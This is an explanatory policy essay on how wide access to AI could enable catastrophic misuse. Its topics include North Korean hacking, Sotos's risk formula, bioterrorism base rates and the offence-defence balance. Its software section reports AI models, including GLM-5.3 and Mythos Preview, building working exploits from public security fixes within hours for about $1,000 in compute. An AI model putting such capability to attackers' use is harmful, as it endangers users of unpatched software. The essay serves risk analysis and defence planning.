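North Korea's nuclear programme took decades and was hard to hide. The reactor that made its plutonium started up at Yongbyon in 1986, and the country held its first nuclear test 20 years later. American satellites photographed the reactor under construction, international inspectors visited it in the 1990s, and earthquake sensors around the world recorded the tests. Governments therefore had years to negotiate, impose sanctions or consider an attack. In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that, according to American officials, North Korea had helped to build.

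The language models used by Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, took up a few folders on a server. An operator could have installed the software in an afternoon, and satellites would not have detected it. A uranium enrichment plant gives foreign intelligence agencies far more to look for, because it has to be built, supplied and powered. Even so, North Korea kept one largely hidden until it showed the plant to visiting American scientists in 2010.

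AI also loses its value faster than a nuclear weapon does. A bomb that worked in 2006 would still destroy a city, but a hacking model becomes less useful as its targets fix their flaws. North Korea then needs a newer model, and it currently has to wait for someone else to make one.

Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI official, says that North Korea uses stolen money to pay for its weapons of mass destruction, so AI that helps it steal also helps it fund them.

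### Could it train a frontier model?

It almost certainly could not do so today. The $13 billion in losses from six years of suspected North Korean hacks is only a little more than Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. North Korea also couldn't spend all of that money on AI, because exchanges freeze some of it, launderers take a share, and the government has other uses for the rest.

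North Korea would find it harder to get the chips than to pay for them. If it spent $400 million in stolen cryptocurrency on specialised chips at $40,000 each, it could buy 10,000, ignoring the premium that smugglers charge. It would need to bring them in unnoticed, along with the equipment to connect them. If each chip took about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster would need 15 megawatts of steady power in a country with frequent blackouts. The cluster would still be small compared with those that train frontier models. Renting the same number of chips abroad would avoid the blackouts, but a customer that large attracts attention.

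A smaller cluster could train a weaker model, and the cost of reaching a given capability falls about fourfold a year. But North Korea would gain little from training a general-purpose model while it can download a better one for free. 38 North finds that its hackers usually choose the easiest method, such as making small changes to other people's open-source software. Retraining a downloaded model for a particular job would fit that habit better than training a new one.

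Theft is the most plausible way for North Korea to get a frontier model. The country is unusually well equipped for it, with hackers who can spend months getting into a company and IT workers who apply for jobs inside AI companies. Running a stolen model would take far fewer chips than training one. North Korea is not publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights.

Because North Korea relies on other people's models, defenders usually get a new capability some months before it does. North Korea would also lose its supply of new models if Chinese and American developers stopped publishing weights, though it would keep every model it had already downloaded.

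A shortage of chips also limits how many copies of a model North Korea can run. A large company can have thousands of copies search for software flaws at once. North Korea might have the same model but, with only a few servers, take months to do what the company does in a day. Chip controls therefore limit the scale of its AI operations more than its access to AI.

### Other small and isolated states

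Any government can download the models that Kimsuky used, and most could buy better hardware more easily than North Korea can. But North Korea spent years training hackers before language models were useful to them, an advantage few other governments have. In 2016, its hackers tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank and got away with $81 million. A state without such people would gain more slowly from AI, although HexagonalRodent's results suggest that AI reduces the skill recruits need.

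Most small states also have more to lose than North Korea. A country that depends on foreign trade, tourism or aid could suffer badly if investigators traced a billion-dollar theft to its government. The North Korean case is most relevant to governments that are already heavily sanctioned and have a powerful neighbour or weapons of their own to protect them. Others might instead shelter a criminal group and take a share of the proceeds, which would give the group a safe base and let the government deny involvement.

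## If many actors could cause a catastrophe, how likely is it that one would?

Other governments can watch and threaten North Korea, but they can't do that with thousands of unknown people. If each of those people could cause a catastrophe, it would take only one to do it. The chance that somebody does depends on how many people have the ability and how likely each is to use it.

The bleakest version of this argument is a proposed answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that if Earth is nothing special, the galaxy should contain other civilisations, yet nobody has found a sign of one. Cooper (2013), in *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, proposes that they all destroy themselves. Cooper argues that any species that builds spacecraft has computers and will soon use them to work out its own genetic chemistry. Some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone. The lack of any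 sign of other civilisations is weak evidence for this, since life or intelligence may be rare. But John Sotos has turned a similar argument into a formula that can be applied to a single planet.

### Sotos's model

Let E be the number of actors able to cause the catastrophe, and P the chance that any one of them causes it in a given year. The chance that one actor gets through a year without doing so is 1 − P. If the actors behave independently, the chance that nobody does it is 1 − P multiplied by itself once for every actor in every year. Over y years, that gives:

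survival = (1 − P)^(Ey)

The median time to catastrophe is the point at which the chance of survival has fallen to one half. Setting survival to ½ and solving for y gives:

y = ln(½) / (E × ln(1 − P)) ≈ 0.7 / (EP)

The approximation works because ln(½) is about −0.7 and, when P is small, ln(1 − P) is almost exactly −P.

If 1,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing the catastrophe in a given year, the combined risk is 0.1% a year. The median time until it happens is about 700 years, and the chance of avoiding it for the first century is about 90%. These results depend only on the number of actors multiplied by each actor's annual chance, so they would be the same for 100,000 actors with a chance of one in 100 million each.

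Sotos estimated access to biotechnology from data in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. He calculated a median survival time of decades to centuries for human civilisation, even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave.

The same arithmetic applies to accidents. Torres imagines that 500 people have access to a "doomsday button" and that each has a 1% chance of pressing it by mistake in any decade. The chance that nobody presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, or less than 1%. But if each person had a one-in-a-million chance per year, the total risk over the decade would be only 0.5%. Torres chose the 1% figure only as an illustration, and the high risk depends on it.

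### When access grows

So far E has been constant. If it grows at a continuous rate g, the median becomes:

y = ln(1 + gM) / g

Here M is the median without growth. With 1,000 actors at the start and P still one in a million, growth of 10% a year (g = ln 1.1, or 0.095) cuts the median from about 700 years to about 44. If the number of actors doubles every year (g = ln 2, or 0.69), the median is about nine years.

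| Actors at the start | No growth | Growth of 10% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70,000 years | 92 years | 16 years |
| 100 | 7,000 years | 68 years | 12 years |
| 1,000 | 700 years | 44 years | 9 years |

Starting with 10 actors instead of 1,000 makes the median time to a catastrophe a hundred times longer if access never grows. If access grows 10% a year, it adds only 48 years, and if access doubles yearly, it adds less than seven. A policy that removes most of today's capable actors therefore gains little time unless it also slows the arrival of new ones.

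Such growth can't continue forever. If E started at 1,000 and doubled every year, it would reach the whole human population within 23 years. The falling price of AI is also a poor guide to how fast E grows in biology, where an attacker needs more than a model.

### What the model leaves out

Violent people copy one another, so their decisions to attack are not independent. Amodei notes that serial killers were common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common in the 1990s and 2000s, although no change in technology explains the shift. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites a rise in jihadist attacks in the West from fewer than five to more than fifteen a year in the 2010s.

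If copying only bunches attacks into a few years, the first catastrophe will tend to come later than the model predicts. But copying can also inspire people who would otherwise have done nothing, which raises P for many actors at once. A frightening epidemic could have the same effect, though Righetti notes that COVID-19 did not seem to make Islamic State or al-Qaeda more interested in biological weapons.

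P is the chance of success, which is much lower than the chance of an attempt. Righetti assumes that only about one in five attacks with a laboratory-made virus would start an epidemic that killed at least 10,000 people. If so, there is an 80% chance that the first attack fails and gives the world a warning. In Sotos's model, P stays the same after a failed attack, but governments would probably react, as the United States did when it tightened its rules on handling dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters of 2001. Attackers can learn too. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, and the police had still not stopped the cult when it attacked the Tokyo subway nine months later.

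The model also has no place for better defences, which could lower E or P and offset some of the growth in access.

Another simplification is to treat each actor as either able or unable to cause the catastrophe. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who should we fear more*, instead treat a biological attack as a chain of steps that take resources to complete. A few actors have vastly more resources than the rest, and the paper concludes that a biological disaster would more likely come from one of them, even though weak actors are far more numerous.

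Suppose, for illustration, that an attack takes ten steps, and that a state has a 90% chance of completing each one while a loner has a 50% chance. The state succeeds in 35% of attempts and the loner in 0.1%, so one hostile state is as dangerous as about 350 loners who each try as often as it does. If AI raises the loner's chance at each step to 70%, the ratio falls to about 12. Powerful actors could therefore quickly stop being the main danger if AI helps with every step, but they would remain so if it helped with only one or two.

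### Different actors, and an unknown P

Giving every actor the same P slightly overstates the chance that nobody acts, because for any given average P, that chance is highest when all the actors are alike. If a million actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting this year, the chance that nobody does is 37%. If instead one of them is certain to act and the others never will, the average P is the same, but the chance that nobody acts is zero. The error is negligible when every actor's P is tiny, and matters only if a few people are close to certain to act.

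The risk also depends on whether the wish to kill is a lasting trait. Suppose that one person in a million would act as soon as they could, and that nobody else ever would. A random group of 1,000 people who gain the ability has a 0.1% chance of including such a person. If nobody in the group acts in the first year, nobody in it ever will, and any further risk comes only from new people gaining the ability. Sotos's formula, by contrast, adds about another 0.1% for the same group every year.

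If all actors share the same P, uncertainty about its value has the opposite effect. Suppose again that there are 1,000 actors, and that P is equally likely to be either zero or 1 in 500,000, which still averages 1 in a million. If P were known to be 1 in a million, the chance of surviving 1,000 years would be 37%. With the uncertainty, the chance is the average of 100% and 14%, or 57%.

This weakens one of Sotos's claims. He calculates that after 80 times the median survival time, only one civilisation in 10^24 would be left, because half of those remaining disappear in each period. He suggests this could explain why we see no sign of other civilisations. But the calculation assumes that all civilisations have the same median. If one in a thousand had a risk 100 times lower, more than half of those safer civilisations would survive that long, or about one in 1,700 of all the original civilisations.

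Uncertainty about P, the chance that a given actor causes a catastrophe in a given year, can raise the near-term risk even as it improves the odds of long-term survival. Suppose the best guess for P is one in a million, but the true value is equally likely to be ten times higher or ten times lower. The average of those two possibilities is about five in a million. For 1,000 actors, the risk over the next ten years rises from 1% to nearly 5%, while the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37% to 45%.

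### Would the people who gain the ability use it?

Amodei argues that the people able to release a plague seldom want to. This negative correlation between ability and motive helps keep P low. He fears that AI will remove it by giving the same ability to people of every temperament.

If he is right, the risk grows faster than the number of capable actors. Suppose 10,000 experts each have a one-in-100-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and AI gives the same ability to 100,000 other people who each have a one-in-10-million chance. The number of capable actors rises elevenfold, but the risk rises about a hundredfold, from 0.01% to about 1% a year.

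Research showing that many terrorists are relatively well educated seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies that anyone who succeeds at a difficult attack must be capable, even if most people who want to carry one out are not. Crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings, better show who would act if ability were no obstacle.

Righetti makes the opposite assumption, estimating that people with a doctorate in laboratory biology are ten times as likely as other science graduates to spend at least a month on an epidemic weapon, because they know it is an option and have a better chance of succeeding. The specialists and forecasters who reviewed the work were divided on whether technical education makes people less likely to radicalise.

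The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Righetti estimates how many people would try, while Amodei is concerned with how many would like to. People seldom attempt what they know they can't do, so the number of attempts today reveals little about how many unskilled people would like to make one. Righetti partly allows for this by doubling the rate of attempts by non-experts in a scenario where AI helps them. If Amodei is right, that rate could rise much more.

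Amodei says the "best objection" to his fears is that few of the people AI could help spread a disease would actually do it. An attacker would need patience and would risk infection. Spreading a disease also wouldn't appeal to someone with military-style fantasies, and the attacker couldn't easily choose who caught it. There is some evidence that attackers prefer other weapons. Righetti reports that al-Qaeda and Islamic State directed their scientists towards chemical weapons and anthrax, which do not spread from person to person.

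Amodei answers that motives can change for any reason or none, and that even a very rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is true for any P above zero, but the wait could be very long. With 100,000 capable people, the median wait is about 7,000 years if P is one in a billion a year, and about seven years if it is one in a million. His reply is persuasive only if P is closer to one in a million, and the historical record has to be the main guide to whether it is.

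### What the record shows about P

Airline pilots are a useful comparison because any of them could kill hundreds of people on a working day. Righetti counts six murder-suicide attempts by commercial pilots between 1970 and 2024. With about 333,000 pilots, that is roughly one attempt per 3 million pilots per year. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation applies a recent pilot count to the whole period. Even at one in 3 million, 333,000 pilots would produce an attempt about every nine years.

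| Act | Rate per year, from Righetti |
|---|---|
| Murder-suicide attempt by a commercial pilot | 1 in 3 million pilots |
| Mass shooting in the United States | 1 in 12 million adults |
| Mass shooting in a public place in the United States | 1 in 66 million adults |
| Plot to assassinate a US president | 1 in 400 million adults |

Righetti thinks that attempts to start an epidemic are more than ten times rarer than pilot murder-suicides or mass shootings. A pilot can act in a moment of despair, whereas a biological attack takes months of work, during which the attacker may change their mind or get caught.

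The closest historical cases involve people with some of the necessary skill. Aum Shinrikyo's leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring on the apocalypse, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) recount in *Existential Terrorism* that Aum turned to violence after failing to win election to Japan's parliament, and sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and a machine for causing earthquakes. One member, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University. According to Amodei, Endo tried to produce anthrax and Ebola but lacked the expertise and resources to succeed.

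Aum may not have wanted everyone dead. The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer, who interviewed members after the subway attack, concluded that they expected to survive an apocalypse started by others and to hold power in Japan afterwards. But a cult that wanted to rule the survivors could still have killed a great many people.

The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at an army laboratory who died before any trial. His suspected motive was to win support for his vaccine programme rather than to kill as many people as possible. In discussions for *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (2018), Swiss life scientists pointed out that the letters were still the only large-scale misuse of research, although many of the tools had been available for years.

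That history is reassuring about experts, but it only loosely limits how high the risk could be. If the yearly risk of a successful attack were 15%, there would still be a 4% chance of seeing none in 20 years. Twenty years without a successful attack is therefore long enough to rule out very high risks, but too short to distinguish a risk of 1% a year from one of 0.01%.

Public records also miss people who gave up or whom the police stopped quietly. They show only about eight incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, roughly one every three years. But some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend to use it.

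Surveys don't give a reliable answer either. When Righetti and colleagues asked biosecurity experts and forecasters what share of people would try to make an epidemic weapon in 2026, the typical answer for laboratory biologists was about one in 100,000. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 such biologists have enough money, which would mean three attempts every two years. That rate seems too high given the historical record, and Righetti treats the survey as an upper limit.

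Righetti combines all this with judgements about skill and secrecy, and estimates that about 89,000 people could now make a dangerous virus without being stopped. The estimated chance that one of them starts an epidemic is 0.15% a year. This implies a P of about one in 60 million and, using Sotos's formula, a median wait of about 460 years, which is similar to the wait in the example with 1,000 actors.

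In the scenario with AI, another 10% of science graduates become able to make a virus as complex as influenza, and AI also helps them plan the attack. No published laboratory trial has shown a gain that large. The number of capable people rises to 981,000 and the risk to about 1% a year, which gives a median wait of 66 years. The risk estimate ranges from 0.15% to almost 13% a year, or a median wait of about 460 years down to five. Six specialists and five forecasters who made their own estimates typically put the increase in risk at 0.1% to 0.6%.

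Righetti's rates of attempt are also inconsistent. The main calculation uses a rate of one in 33 million a year for science graduates. That rate is based partly on the 32 known plots against US presidents since the Second World War, which the main text spreads over 400 million person-years. The appendix gives the correct figure of one plot per 400 million person-years, and concludes that about one person in a billion would seriously attempt to cause an epidemic in a given year. Using that rate would cut the estimated risk from science graduates about thirtyfold. Counting the missing attempts would raise the estimate, but nobody knows whether there are enough of them to offset the cut.

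### Extinction is a different question

Cooper and Sotos are concerned with the end of a civilisation. Righetti counts any epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people, and assumes that a typical one kills about 2.5 million, or about 0.03% of humanity. So an estimate of P for one of these events can't be used for the other.

In late 2025, 272 experts surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at more than 10% within five years, even with practical safeguards. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack could qualify through financial losses alone. The estimate also includes attacks by states.

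The experts may also have been reluctant to give low numbers. Even with safeguards, they gave each of the 24 risks in the survey a chance of more than 5%. If the risks were independent, that would mean at least a 70% chance of one or more catastrophes in five years. The risks overlap, so the combined chance would be lower, but the answers are still a poor guide to how likely a small group is to kill a million people.

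Kallenborn and Ackerman consider the chance that terrorists cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation "extremely low" in the near to medium term. To kill everyone, a disease would have to overcome natural limits on its spread and human efforts to stop it. However, the past offers less reassurance about extinction than about smaller disasters, because nobody would survive an extinction to record it.

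Very few ideologies call for killing everyone. Kallenborn and Ackerman identify three that might. Some apocalyptic believers want to destroy a corrupt world so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists see humanity as a disease, and in 1989 an article in the *Earth First! Journal* called for research on a virus that would kill only humans. A strict form of negative utilitarianism, the view that morality is about reducing suffering, could imply that ending all human life would be good.

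Many people with such beliefs still want survivors. The environmental group RISE planned to kill everyone except a small band of revolutionaries, who would repopulate the Earth. The bomber Theodore Kaczynski wanted to destroy industrial civilisation rather than the human species. Such people might still try to kill billions, so whether they want survivors matters more for estimating the chance of extinction than for protecting the public.

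In 2023, Kallenborn and Ackerman knew of no violent group that had explicitly adopted negative utilitarianism. In 2025, a man who believed that nobody should be born bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. He used conventional explosives and killed only himself, but the case shows that a philosophy of this kind can lead to violence.

Kallenborn and Ackerman think it almost certain that, among about 8 billion people, at least a handful want to exterminate humanity. An individual would probably need help, and it is much harder to find several capable people who share that wish. This difficulty has protected everyone else, but AI could weaken that protection by doing the work of accomplices, as it already has for some hackers.

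## Does wide access to AI help attackers or defenders more?

Defenders can use AI too, and the richest have better models than any small actor. How much that helps depends on the offence–defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb the attack. The balance differs among software, disease and drones, and within software it also depends on who owns the computer.

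### The hopeful argument

The same progress that brings a dangerous capability within reach of a small actor also improves the leading developers' models (the performance effect). By the time a criminal can use the capability, the leading developers have already had it for a while and have something better. Pilz and colleagues suggest that these developers could use their better models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers with weaker models exploit them. Even if progress levels off and everyone's models become equally good, a rich defender can run more copies of a model, and run them faster, than a small attacker can.

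Having a better model than the attacker protects defenders only if a defence exists, people put it in place before the attack, and greater capability makes a difference. Any of these conditions can fail. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very capable protein-predicting model could easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. A hospital may fail to install an available fix for a software flaw. A better model can also do little about a bomb that has already gone off.

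The argument also assumes that whoever has the best model will use it to protect other people. Anthropic did so in 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview. According to Fasano and colleagues, these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months later, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which can also build complete exploits, so defenders had only a short head start on fixing thousands of flaws in software that millions of people use.

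### When both sides look harder

People often express the offence–defence balance as a ratio. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio can change when both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because an invader can go round the end, so building the other half much more than doubles the protection. France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and in 1940 the German army went round it.

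Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender has not. Suppose that a program has N flaws, and that the attacker finds A of them and the defender D. If both search at random, the defender misses a fraction (N − D)/N of whatever the attacker finds, so the attacker can expect to have:

zero days = A × (N − D) / N

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

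| Flaws each side finds | Zero days the attacker can expect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0 |

When an attacker and a defender each find only a few flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so the defender's work hardly hinders the attacker. As both find more, their discoveries increasingly overlap, until the defender has found every flaw and the attacker has none left to use. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, because extra effort on both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

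Even a defender with more resources than the attacker can become more vulnerable for a time as AI helps both sides find flaws. Suppose a large program has 1,000 flaws and the defender always finds ten times as many as the attacker. If the attacker finds 1 and the defender finds 10, the attacker can expect about one zero day, a flaw the defender hasn't found. If AI makes both sides 50 times as productive, the attacker finds 50, the defender finds 500, and the attacker can expect 25 zero days. That number falls to zero only when the defender has found all 1,000 flaws. When the defender has found 990, the attacker can still expect about one zero day, which may be enough for an attack.

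In the model, the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and nobody adds new flaws. If both sides use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defender. New code helps the attacker by adding flaws, and AI lets people write a great deal of it. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the short-term effect of automated flaw-finding ambiguous. They expect defenders to win clearly only if defenders can find the great majority of flaws faster than developers introduce new ones.

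Some well-funded projects may be getting closer to that point. In April 2026, LWN (2026), a news site for Linux users, quoted security specialists who had found no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. They thought this would help defenders in the long run, because attackers could once spend months of costly human effort on a single flaw that machines would miss, and that advantage shrinks when machines can find all flaws cheaply. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives an example from the sandbox, the part of the browser that stops a malicious web page from taking over the rest of the computer. Mozilla had struggled to find sandbox flaws by fuzzing, which means feeding a program unusual inputs until something breaks, and AI analysis covered the sandbox much more thoroughly.

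### Between the fix and the update

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, a developer has to write a fix and get it to users, and the fix can reveal the flaw. Mozilla publishes Firefox's source code, so anyone can see its security fixes before they reach the browser's 200 million users.

In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) and their colleagues at Epoch AI tested how much that delay matters now. They gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 only the information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built a working attack for each of the six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Once a victim opened a web page, the attacker could read files on the victim's computer. Each attack cost about $1,000 in compute. The model had up to 48 hours for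 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

Firefox and Chrome both issue updates every week, which is quick for the software industry, but a week is several times longer than GLM-5.3 needed. Finding flaws faster can therefore expose users for a time, because attackers can learn about a flaw from any fix that developers publish before users receive it. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and moving them more quickly from test versions to the public one.

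The $1,000 figure understates what a newcomer would pay. The researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic test environment. The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after the researchers reported it, so the next attacker will have to find another. The researchers spent a similar amount on Chrome without success, though they warn that a better model or better instructions might change that. They make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

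Keeping source code secret gives less protection than it once did. In a 2026 test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview studied 21 security fixes for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. It built eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). On Firefox, the same model produced working exploits for 8 of 18 fixes. This result is not comparable with GLM-5.3's six out of six, because one release can contain many fixes and an attacker can choose the most promising.

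For many organisations, the longest delay in fixing a flaw comes after the update is available. Axios notes that most cyberattacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched. Technical staff often have to test an update in case it crashes something, and installing it may mean taking a system out of service. A hospital, for example, can't switch off its patient records whenever a fix arrives. A better AI model doesn't help much if the delay comes from waiting for a time when the system can be down.

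AI might shorten this delay as well. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) describes a possible future in which organisations use AI agents to find and patch flaws in other companies' products without waiting for the vendor. But a hospital that did this would still have to check that its patch didn't break anything, and it would have less reason to trust that patch than the vendor's.

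### Proving that flaws are absent

A defender who searches a program for flaws never knows how many are left. Formal verification can rule out certain kinds of flaw by proving mathematically that the program has some stated property for every input in a given range. The proof is written so that a computer can check each step. Until recently, this took far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

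In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The project produced 180 million lines of proofs (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), more than any human team would have attempted for ordinary software.

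A proof does more than a patch because it rules out a whole class of flaws at once. For that class, N in Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula falls to zero, so attackers have no flaws to find even as their models improve. However, someone has to update the proof when the code changes.

Claude proved a narrower claim than that these libraries are secure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 places where test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs assume a simplified mathematical model of a RISC-V computer running Linux, whereas most laptops and phones use other processors.

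Many serious software flaws never cause a crash. A bank's website may run smoothly while letting one customer read another's statements. Automated tools usually miss such flaws because nothing visibly fails. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with flaws of this type, in which software breaks unwritten rules about how it should behave. The company's researchers tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This is useful to defenders, but it is another search method, so it can't guarantee that every flaw has been found.

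To prove that the bank's website is safe, someone would have to write down exactly who may see what. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that this is now the difficult part, because AI has made the proofs themselves much easier to produce. They work for a company that sells verification, so they benefit from saying that customers still need experts, but the point is sound. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but is still not much reassured to hear that a system has been verified. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* adds that people may not adopt the verified code. The hackers who robbed Binance in October 2026 first deceived one of its engineers with a fake job interview, which no proof about a library would have prevented.

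Wide access to AI probably widens the gap between well-defended and badly defended targets. A browser maker with good engineers and automatic updates may end up safer than before. A clinic with old software and one overworked technician is in more danger, because attackers who once needed rare skills to exploit the flaw revealed by a new fix can now get a downloaded model to do it.

### Disease

Amodei argues that biology inherently favours attackers, because a pathogen spreads by itself, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccines and treatment across a whole population. Doctors must notice something unusual, and a laboratory must identify the cause. Then companies have to design a vaccine, test it and make hundreds of millions of doses, and health workers have to deliver them to people who may not want them.

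Better AI speeds up some of these steps much more than others. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Britain, the first country to approve a fully tested vaccine, began vaccinating the public only in December. By then, the virus had killed about 1.5 million people, according to official counts. Testing, manufacturing and approval took nearly all of those eleven months, so a model that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved almost no time.

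Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and the number doubles every week. Developing a new vaccine in 100 days would be extraordinarily fast, but by then about 2 million people would have caught the disease. Detecting the outbreak and starting work on the vaccine a week earlier would halve that number. Most of the benefit therefore comes from laboratories, surveillance and factories that already exist when the outbreak begins.

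In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), Generous, Cook and Pruet, all affiliated with Los Alamos National Laboratory, describe defence planning as trying to build defences as fast as science gives a country's enemies new options. They expect AI to speed up the arrival of those options much more than the building of defences. Their suggestions include a distributed system of rapid countermeasures against biological and chemical weapons, but they admit that countries have always been reluctant to pay for defences against threats that may never appear.

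A biological attack is still hard to carry out because, as the laboratory trials suggest, making the weapon is difficult. At present, that difficulty protects people better than any vaccine programme does. The asymmetry between attackers and defenders matters once an attacker can make the weapon.

Some defences work against almost any airborne pathogen, which is the best argument against this pessimism. A well-fitted N95 respirator filters out at least 95% of airborne particles, whatever virus they carry. Ventilation and air filters remove infectious particles from a room. Far-UVC, a form of ultraviolet light that barely penetrates human skin, can inactivate microbes in the air while people are present, although researchers are still studying its long-term safety and the ozone it produces. People can use all of these before anyone has identified the pathogen, and altering a virus to evade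 a vaccine doesn't help it get through a filter.

Such barriers can end an outbreak even if they are imperfect. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections and respirators prevent half of the rest, the average falls to 0.75, so each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. With cleaner air alone, the average would be 1.5 and the disease would keep spreading, though more slowly.

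Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to later research, but their idea of covering every point of attack helps explain why barriers against infection are promising. Disease enters the body by only a few routes, so defenders could conceivably block them all. Defenders who rely on vaccines would instead have to prepare for a practically endless range of pathogens that someone might make.

Masks and air filters would leave gaps in practice. People take off their masks to eat, families share bedrooms, and filters don't stop diseases that spread through food, water or insects. Masks and filters also need to be stocked or installed before an outbreak, because a sudden rush for respirators would empty the shops, as it did in 2020. That depends much more on money and organisation than on having the best AI. The argument that defenders will use better AI to outthink attackers is therefore weak in biology,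 though there is still reason for hope, because preparing early could protect people.

### Cheap drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe also consider missiles and drones. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, that is 0.4 missiles from a salvo of 10 and 4 from a salvo of 100, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger salvo. More spending on both sides therefore favours the attacker. The ship probably can't solve this by launching far more interceptors at once, because they would get in one another's way.

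Defensive drones might do better because they can hover, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. A large enough swarm could perhaps fill the air around a target. Garfinkel and Dafoe call it plausible but far from certain that very large swarms would eventually favour the defender. Armed swarms were speculative when they wrote in 2019. Since then, cheap attack drones have become an everyday weapon in the war in Ukraine.

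Terrorists can choose targets that are less well defended than a warship. A government might protect an airport or a parliament, but it can't keep a swarm of defensive drones above every street market. AI also makes defense harder because a drone that steers itself doesn't need the radio link that jammers block. But a small drone carries a small charge and, unlike a pathogen, doesn't multiply. Killing ten times as many people takes roughly ten times as many drones, which costs more and is harder to hide.

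### Where a better model helps

The domains differ mostly because of how quickly people can put a defence in place and whether they are short of intelligence or something else.

| Target | Is there a defence? | Can it be ready in time? | Does a better model help the defender? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that updates itself | Yes | Usually, but a week can now be too long | A great deal |
| Software that people seldom update | Yes | Often not | Little, until someone installs the fix |
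| People, protected by vaccines | Not at first, for a new pathogen | Rarely before serious harm | With design, much less with testing and delivery |
| People, protected by barriers | Yes, for airborne disease | Only with preparation | Little |
| Places within reach of drones | Partly | At a limited number of sites | Somewhat |

In software, attackers will probably gain more than defenders over the next few years, mainly against organisations that patch slowly. Defenders could gain more later if verified code becomes normal and updates arrive within hours. In biology, wider access helps attackers more, and will until barriers are common or vaccines arrive far sooner. Drones favour attackers where targets are unguarded, but each attack does limited damage.

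Attackers can also switch domains, though their motives limit which ones they choose. A ransomware gang that can no longer break into hospital networks has no use for a pathogen and would probably turn to fraud. Someone who wants to kill as many people as possible has no such reason to avoid biology, where defences are slowest.

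## Can access to dangerous AI be restricted, and for how long?

Defences against a man-made disease would take months or years to put in place, so governments have a strong reason to slow the spread of any model that could help someone make such a disease. Policy researchers call this nonproliferation, a term from the treaties that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes an unusually thorough case for it. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.

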